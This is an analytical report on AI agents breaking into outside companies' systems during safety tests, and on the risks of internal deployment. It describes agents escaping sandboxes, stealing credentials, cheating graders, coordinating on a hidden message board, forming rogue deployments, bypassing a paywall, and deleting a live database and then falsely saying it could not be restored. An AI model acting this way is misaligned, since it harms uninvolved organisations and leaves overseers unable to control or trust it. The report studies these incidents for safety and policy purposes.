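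Google's case happened in May but was the last to become public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems during Irregular's pre-deployment test. Irregular had not meant the model to have internet access. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems, and that it took no information. On those facts, this is the mildest of the confirmed break-ins.

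As in the Opus 4.7 incident, the made-up company in Gemini's test had the same name as a real one. Irregular ran both tests, so the two models may have attacked the same firm.

Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. That may be a little harsh, since Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Google first heard then, it stayed silent for about seven weeks, still much longer than OpenAI's one day.

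Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified other developers at about the same time. Google, and probably Meta, may therefore have learned of their break-ins only because Anthropic had searched its records. Anthropic did so only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

### Other cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki site as a message board, and the company did not disclose this for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). On 16 September the company published six more reports of misbehaviour (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six involved unreleased models in training or testing. According to Kanchwala (*OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*), the models concealed errors, misused credentials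 and moved files online.

These additional cases did comparatively little damage. In late July, OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as large or as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. But the cases show that agents also caused problems outside hacking tests.

### How serious was it?

| Tests run by or for | Model and stage | Safeguards | Internet access | Consequences | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
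| OpenAI | Research prototype never meant for release, with GPT-5.6 Sol; internal test | Product filters off; reasoning not monitored | None intended; agents broke out | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private repositories copied; credentials stolen | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July |
| Anthropic | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model; tests before release | Filters and monitoring off; safety training kept | None intended; left open by mistake | Malicious package run on 15 systems; several hundred rows of production data exposed; records deleted | Anthropic, reviewing old records, 24 July and August |
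| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; outside test | Filters off | Granted on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions; no real-world harm found | AISI, 28 July |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1; outside test | Unclear | Opened by mistake | One company breached; systems reportedly changed | Probably Irregular, late July |
| Google | Gemini; outside test before deployment | Unclear | Opened by mistake | Three companies breached; reportedly no information taken | Irregular told developers in late July |

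In these incidents, agents broke into the real systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. They stole working credentials, copied private data and, in at least one case, deleted records. If human hackers had done the same, the attack on Hugging Face would count as a major breach, and the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents would be smaller but still criminal.

There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and no sign of catastrophic loss. Even the Hugging Face attack falls far short of what California's law treats as catastrophic. These cases are not proof that agents have already caused a disaster.

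The damage these incidents could have done also matters. The agents inside Hugging Face had enough access to do much more harm than they did, and they seem to have been looking for ways to cheat on a test. Hugging Face distributes AI models and data to many other organisations, so an intruder with the same access who wanted to cause harm could have reached many of them.

There are probably other cases that nobody has found. Two of the victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing, and several of the break-ins were discovered only when someone went back through old records. The delay before anyone identified the agents responsible ranged from three days at AISI to about seven months for the early version of Opus 4.6. Companies that have not searched as hard as Anthropic may have similar incidents in their records.

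Most of the harm happened before the stage at which many rules begin to apply. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule triggered by release would never have applied to it, however dangerous it became. Such a rule would have covered only the customer version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the safeguards that OpenAI removed for the test. The rule would eventually have applied to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but probably after the break-ins, because Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model.

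## Did capability or the test set-up cause those incidents?

Almost all of these break-ins required both a test that let an agent reach real systems and a model that then attacked them, so looking for a single cause is not very useful. A better question is what would have happened if only the model or only the set-up had been different. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have all published evidence on this, some of it from experiments.

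### The case for blaming the set-up

In its four cases, Anthropic left the internet open by mistake. It also told its models that they were in a simulation and didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic pointed out in July that builders of hacking tests routinely add realistic details, so a model could not tell from a real-looking website that it had left the exercise. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The models used only basic techniques, so the break-ins did not depend on exceptional hacking ability.

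Anthropic later changed its mind about part of this argument, but in September it still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access but had not told them to leave real people alone. It also found that in some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits.

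Missing safeguards also partly explain the incidents. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. In those experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level in the test set-up.

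The result about filters is limited because the test could not have run with the filters on. Anthropic's filters triggered almost as soon as they processed the instructions, because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

The set-up explanation is weakest for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had put barriers between its agents and the internet, and the agents got through them by finding previously unknown software flaws. The isolation failed because of what the agents could do, and the same barriers might well have contained a weaker model.

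### What Anthropic found when it looked again

Anthropic based its July account largely on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the company concluded that the model believed this. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as the configuration error. One was biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, where a model continues a task even though this could cause harm.

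To test for biased reasoning, researchers took the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could tell the real internet from a simulation, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

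The researchers also used resampling, which means rewinding the record of a run to a chosen point, changing a detail, and letting the model continue from there many times. If the change affects what the model does next, that detail probably mattered.

For Mythos 5, they added clearer signs of a real system just before the model committed to its most harmful plan. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. It gave up its original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when given right before the next step, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier.

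Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the attack was authorised. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real only reduced how often the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So a sentence or two in the original instructions might have prevented what was probably the most damaging of the four incidents.

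The internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, which seemed encouraging in July but now looks more like luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. In another experiment, researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times during its incident, but a fault in the test software kept it going. A working way to end the task might have prevented both incidents.

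These experiments are limited because the edits may have looked artificial to the models, each rerun started from a record that already contained bad behaviour, and other AI models graded most of the results. But these limits can't easily explain the large differences between conditions. The differences show that the models behaved in ways a careful human tester would not, and that fairly small changes to the set-up could have stopped them.

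### Capability and inclination

Anthropic also ran a range of models through a simulated version of the hacking test that it built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models, and between 12% and 39% for five others.

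The set-up was broadly the same for all the models, so the choice of model mattered. But the differences in their behavior don't follow capability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in a closely related comparison, yet it behaved far better than Mythos 5. In another simulation, models received ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without crossing a boundary. Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a less powerful line, tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

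The models differ here in inclination, which researchers usually call "propensity" and which affects how often a model oversteps. A capability threshold would put Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same class. That is a reasonable guide to how much damage they could do, but it hides a large difference in how likely they are to do it.

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it found a training decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. The company released the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable and the two had scored about the same on safety tests. It now considers this a mistake. Its checks before release had not shown how serious the problem was.

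The 82% figure comes from a simulated replication and does not estimate how Mythos 5 would behave on the real internet. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The automated system playing the outside world was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic is wary even of using the results to rank the models precisely. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is probably real, since it is wide and fits what happened in the actual incident.

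### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks based on real software flaws. According to Willison, researchers at four universities and institutes designed it, with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their secret message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

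METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the required way, though some of the 198 may just be very hard. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has little to do except look for another way to pass. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. It had given some of them far more time to reason than its products allow.

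All of this points to the set-up, but the same report also contains evidence that points to the model. OpenAI had trained the research prototype to be persistent. When it reviewed the training records, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during training. The model had sometimes earned rewards for both. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

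Impossible tasks do not fully explain the incidents. AISI reports that agents overstepped in some runs even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. The problem also occurs outside hacking tests. The first warning signs at OpenAI, in May, came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet and another that needed a protein database. Neither agent could get a file its task required. Missing files are common in ordinary work, so a model that is safe only when it can finish every task is not safe enough for office use.

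### What the outside investigators saw

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the best independent evidence on what the OpenAI agents were doing. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research prototype and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show how much more likely the prototype was than Sol to join the attack, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched.

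Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents had clear limits. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In the samples they checked, the investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Many noted that it was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Yet over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

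The agents did not need the attack to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they thought an automated grader would check how they had got them. Most joined the attack to learn more about this grader. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

This is strong evidence against treating the Hugging Face case as an honest mistake by the agents. The investigation's main weakness is that people could read only a small part of such a large record. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

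There is no equivalent yet for Anthropic's incidents, because METR does not seem to have published any findings from its investigation of them, which was initially planned to last eight weeks. In a separate METR document from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. For now, almost all the evidence about what caused Claude's behaviour comes from Anthropic itself.

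### Why the rates cannot be compared

The published figures could support almost any view of how common this behaviour is:

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's replication | Runs in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action | 150 simulated runs designed to tempt it | 82% |
| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 122 runs of one challenge, with the internet open | 8% |
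| Anthropic's first search | Runs that broke into real systems | 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's wider search | Runs that broke into real systems | About 481 million records of many kinds | 0.0000015% |

AISI's rate is more than five million times the rate from Anthropic's wider search, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison of how dangerous the tests were, because most of Anthropic's 481 million records gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone. Those records include training exercises and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. All of AISI's agents had internet access and instructions to hack something.

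AISI also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic's four incidents are cases where a model got into someone's system. AISI's ten runs were not independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a capable model had a live connection, no safeguards and a task it could not finish as intended, but nobody has published that number. If only 100 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search met all these conditions, the six bad runs would give a rate of 6%, close to AISI's rate. If 10,000 runs met them, the rate would be 0.06%.

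METR, which runs similar tests on many companies' models, reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026). That is mildly reassuring, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how many of those tests offered the same opportunity.

### Were the disclosures publicity?

In the largest case, the order of events makes it hard to believe that OpenAI exaggerated the incident or even welcomed it. The suspicion is fair, because AI companies can benefit from stories about how formidable their models are. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and later published its own detailed account of the attack.

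Outsiders can vouch for parts of the other cases. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, confirmed that agents in AISI's test had broken its rules, and it helped to remove what the agents had left there. AISI has no model to promote, and Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper had reported it, which suggests that Google wasn't seeking publicity.

Much of what the companies disclosed is also embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's failure to act on several warnings. Anthropic admitted it had released the worse-behaved version of a model partly because its staff preferred using it.

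The break-ins are well established, but there is more reason to doubt the companies' interpretations of them, particularly where only the developer has seen the records. Anthropic cites the incidents to support its view that the industry should pace AI development. OpenAI's report presents its agents as a "critical shift in the security landscape", a description that is alarming but also flattering to the company's technology. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, instead accuses OpenAI of playing the problem down, objecting that the company treats the failure as mostly prosaic and quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

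### Why testing was the riskier stage

In these incidents, a single run of a hacking task did more harm before release than it would have done after, because the testers had removed filters and monitoring that release would have restored. Rules that ease scrutiny for early trials are based on the assumption that a system does less harm before release.

OpenAI's experiments give a rough idea of how much product safeguards matter. If safeguards make an attack 100 times less likely, 1,000 test runs without them can be expected to produce as many attacks as 100,000 runs of the same task with them. A small number of tests can therefore be as dangerous as much wider use, but only if the tasks are similar. Most customers never ask a model to break into anything, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

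Removing safeguards had been normal practice for years, and so had open internet access in AISI's hacking tests, but the models had changed. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The July exercise gives some support to the idea that the model made the difference. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions only by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 78 of the 122 runs. Five other models had the same open internet access in the remaining 44 runs.

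## Can everyday use inside a developer cause serious harm?

Staff at AI companies not only test unreleased models but also use them to work on the company's code, research and computer systems, often weeks before outsiders get access. This use has caused no known catastrophe. Concern about it is based on some small incidents, a few measurements of what internal agents can do, and a good deal of projection.

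### How long, and with what access

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Later models seem to have been launched after less internal use, although outsiders rarely know exactly how long it lasted. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues give that figure as the period of internal use, but OpenAI may have had the model for longer. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners and did not plan a general release.

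Agents now do much more in a week, so a shorter wait doesn't mean less internal use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. When progress is easy to check, they finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They are much weaker at tasks that require strategic judgement, stealth or predicting what an opponent will do.

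Internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and private code. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video essay from a careers nonprofit, explains that most people who use agents at technology companies give them all of their own permissions and let them act without asking for approval each time. An agent working for a research scientist can do almost anything that scientist can do. Model weights are a partial exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta and xAI had no publicly known rule of this kind.

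In January 2025, METR described three ways in which everyday use inside a developer could harm the public: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and agents pursuing goals nobody intended. That April, Stix and colleagues described in more detail what could follow if companies secretly used such agents to automate AI research. Most of this was a forecast at the time.

### Theft of the model

A thief who gets into the developer's systems, perhaps with an employee's help, can copy the model's weights to other machines. The developer can't recall the copy, and its filters, monitoring and account bans don't affect it because they run on the developer's own servers. The thief can then retrain the model to remove its safety training, use it for attacks, or use it to build further models.

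Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one and possibly harder, which makes sense because a popular product has to run on many more machines. But a stolen internal model may be worth more to a thief, because it can be more capable than anything on sale and the people defending other systems have had no chance to prepare for it.

The clearest recent evidence of attackers' interest comes from METR, an evaluator. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near misses. The incidents show that organisations close to the developers are targets, but both were far less serious than the theft of an unreleased model, which remains a projection.

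### Misuse by insiders

An employee or contractor who already has permission to use an internal model, perhaps a "helpful-only" version, could ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The model could do work that would otherwise take several skilled people, any of whom might have objected or told someone. The insider could also tamper with the model or pass a copy to a foreign government.

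Tools that could be used for serious harm exist inside at least one developer. Anthropic made a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview and used it in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. The trial was legitimate safety research and needed a model without the usual refusals. Delaney and colleagues would judge the danger by comparing such a model with what the public can already get. If a released model gives nearly the same help, access to the internal one adds little risk.

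Stix and colleagues worry more about a company's leaders. A company whose AI does most of its research could gain great economic and political power before governments noticed, and use that power to weaken democratic institutions. Controls on employees do little to prevent this, because the company's leaders set those controls.

There is less public evidence on insiders than on misbehaving agents. METR's main study of internal use covered only agents, and companies have good reason to keep their defences against employees confidential. The danger is plausible because spies and disgruntled staff are familiar problems in other industries, but nobody outside the companies can estimate its size.

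### A misaligned agent in the company's systems

This route can begin with an ordinary assignment, in which an employee gives an agent a hard task and limited computing power. The agent cannot finish within the limit, and its training has rewarded it for appearing to succeed, so it looks for a way around the limit. Because it has the employee's permissions, it can start extra jobs on the company's machines. If nobody notices, the company has what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

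At that point the company has only lost some computing power. Serious harm would need further steps, such as planting flaws in the company's code, sabotaging safety research or copying the weights elsewhere. An agent could also corrupt the data or code used to train the next model, so that the fault remained after the agent was gone. Stix and colleagues worried about this most with agents that hide their aims, because the company would keep giving them more resources and more of the research to do.

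METR has good evidence for the first steps, mostly from tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when the task was hard enough. 80,000 Hours reports another case, in which the account Opus 4.6 was supposed to use had run out of credit. The model noted that the grader checked only its output, then found a free AI service online and used that instead. Companies report much lower rates of cheating overall, because cheating becomes common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

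A case from real work became public in October 2026. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using Claude internally for a statistics project when the model, without anyone asking it to, requested a token that let it query a dashboard of vote counts that the state of Georgia normally charges for. Claude did not touch voter registration or change any records. Anthropic told the state and the White House, and says it has since blocked this kind of action.

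Any harm was tiny. Georgia's secretary of state's office said the same data was free on its public website, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). The case matters more as an example of how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle during a routine job. Anthropic had already found other examples that month of Claude getting around a token or fee to reach data.

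The stage at which the incident happened is slightly unclear. Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026) quoted a statement that the access happened "in a training run", while the updated Axios article describes internal use. Anyone applying a rule that treats training and internal use differently would need to know which description is right.

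Nobody has published a rate for such events. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating a very large number of cases, but these were not limited to internal use.

### What METR found at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside assessment of internal agents. It covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each let METR use its strongest internal models and read their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

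METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden one of any significant scale from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, estimated that the company would catch a misbehaving model within days or at most weeks if it tried to do anything substantial, and that staff could then find and reverse most of what it had done.

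Keeping a rogue deployment going takes many more correct steps than starting one. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step without a mistake that exposes it. It then has a 60% chance of completing 10 steps but only a 0.6% chance of completing 100. If the chance per step rises to 99%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 37%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest gain in reliability could make METR's finding much less reassuring. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

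The events of July fit the distinction METR drew. During OpenAI's hacking tests, agents took control of internal systems without anyone recognising what was happening, but they did not keep running once the company understood and began shutting them down. Those agents were under test, so they are only loosely comparable to agents doing everyday work.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in its assessment. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but METR depends on good relations with them, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly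 defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which had the weakest controls.

The results are also getting old. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but on 5 December its home page listed no second four-company report. In the meantime, METR spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. It found vulnerabilities in the system as of 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

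### Research that outsiders cannot follow

AI can also cause harm inside a developer when every agent follows its instructions. The company uses its best model to write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and is better at research. The company may keep that model to itself, because releasing it would help competitors do the same. Outsiders would then judge the danger from released models, and regulators, safety researchers and people who defend computer networks would have less time to prepare for each new level of ability.

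In 2025 this was a projection. There are now some measurements of the acceleration itself, chiefly in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's team interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. It compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using an index that combines many benchmarks.

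| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

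AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it covers well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it may not carry over to more complex work. Readers also have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

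Outsiders could easily have missed the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when the data includes models that Anthropic has not released.

Anthropic's public account also lagged. In August it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

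Those decimals matter because Anthropic's policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

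Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Suppose that more training compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units while compute still contributes one requires three from better methods. Finding those methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output requires nine times as much labour.

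Cotra's own range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. On the same assumptions, METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would imply a speed-up of only about three, so the result depends heavily on an estimate that is still uncertain. The staff's figure also deserves caution. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey was weak evidence, partly because its sample was small and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

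Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had warned in mid-2026 that writing much more code need not speed up research by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, even instant coding only doubles their output. This is a good reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up of researchers, but a weaker objection to METR's main estimate, which measures how fast the models improved rather than how much code people wrote.

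Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year, though one unexpected bottleneck could prevent that. The measured speedup already makes oversight harder. At twice the old pace, a regulator who receives a summary every three months must catch up on as much new capability as six months used to bring.

### Do staff, logs and self-interest already restrain companies?

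A sceptic can reply that an agent or employee would find it hard to do serious harm unnoticed inside an AI company. Hundreds of technically skilled people work there. Activity leaves traces in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and anyone hiding it would have to keep all of them consistent. The company would also be the first victim of sabotage or theft, so it has strong reasons to prevent both even without a legal requirement.

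Much of the evidence suggests that everyday use inside a developer is unlikely to cause serious harm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Agents also still make poor decisions over long periods. In one test, Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and in four attempts it made nothing. Companies have also tightened their controls as models have improved. Anthropic now runs a 24-hour review before internal use begins, which is close to METR's January 2025 recommendation that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

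I find this fairly convincing for the agents METR studied in early 2026, but less convincing as a forecast. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety arguments based on what a model cannot do are most likely to fail as models improve. Logs help only if somebody understands them, and at OpenAI the signs were present for weeks before the July break-in. A company also has more reason to prevent its own losses than other people's. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have careful staff, good records and strong reasons to avoid accidents, yet governments still impose security rules on them, as METR noted in 2025.

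The sceptic's argument is weakest for accelerated research. A company can catch a thief or a misbehaving agent through logs and alert colleagues, but accelerated research involves nothing improper to catch. The company wants faster research, and it has a commercial interest in speeding up further and telling competitors as little as possible.

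## What would oversight keyed only to capability miss, and what would it cost?

Evidence from hacking tests and from work inside AI companies favours close scrutiny of very capable models before release, but it doesn't establish that capability should be the only trigger for oversight. Some systems cause harm without having any dangerous capability, and heavy requirements on capable models could obstruct the research that identifies which models are dangerous.

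### Facial recognition in South Wales

In a trial between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions. Cameras on vehicles or poles filmed people at large public events. Software compared each face with a watchlist, and an officer checked any possible match before anyone acted on it. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff, sued and lost. But the Court of Appeal held unanimously in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had acted unlawfully.

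The software could only match faces, so no threshold for hacking or weapons skills would have applied to it. The trial used only a few cameras on a few dozen days, but it may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were of no interest to the police.

Bridges won on three of five grounds. The first was privacy, because no clear rules governed where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. One watchlist category, people of possible interest for intelligence purposes, could in effect cover anyone. Better software would not have fixed this, and a more accurate system might have made such a loose watchlist more intrusive. The second was that the force wrongly assumed in its data protection assessment that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The third was that the force had not taken the reasonable steps its equality duty required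 to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Calling the project a trial did not help the police's case. One police document justified the wide range of locations by saying "As we are testing the technology", which the judges said underlined their concern. The lower court had accepted that reviewing events as the trial went along was the right approach to the equality duty. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the duty is the same in a trial as in any other use, and added that gathering information about bias may matter even more before or during a trial. This weakens the argument that pilots should have lighter rules so that people can learn from them, because the force had failed to learn something basic.

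The trial's figures show why somebody needed to check the system. Over roughly a year, 208 of its 290 alerts were wrong. Among alerts for women, 82% were wrong, compared with 66% for men. The gap does not prove bias, because two faces on the watchlist accounted for a number of the false alerts for women, and nobody knew how many women and men had walked past. The force couldn't count them because the system deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect privacy. The manufacturer would not release the details of its training data.

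The judgment did not ban the technology. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the judges granted only a declaration. They found the use of the technology proportionate because its potential benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was minor, and they saw no clear evidence that the software was biased.

A supporter of capability thresholds can fairly reply that nobody designed them for cases like this. Human rights, data protection and equality law applied because of what the police were doing to people, regardless of the software's deployment stage or capability. Thresholds leave a gap only if they replace such laws, or if a legislature assumes that systems below the threshold need no oversight.

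### A coding agent with access to live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent by building an app, and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

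Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent wrote that it had panicked, which is poor evidence of the cause. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. The experiment was a customer's informal trial and involved no regulator.

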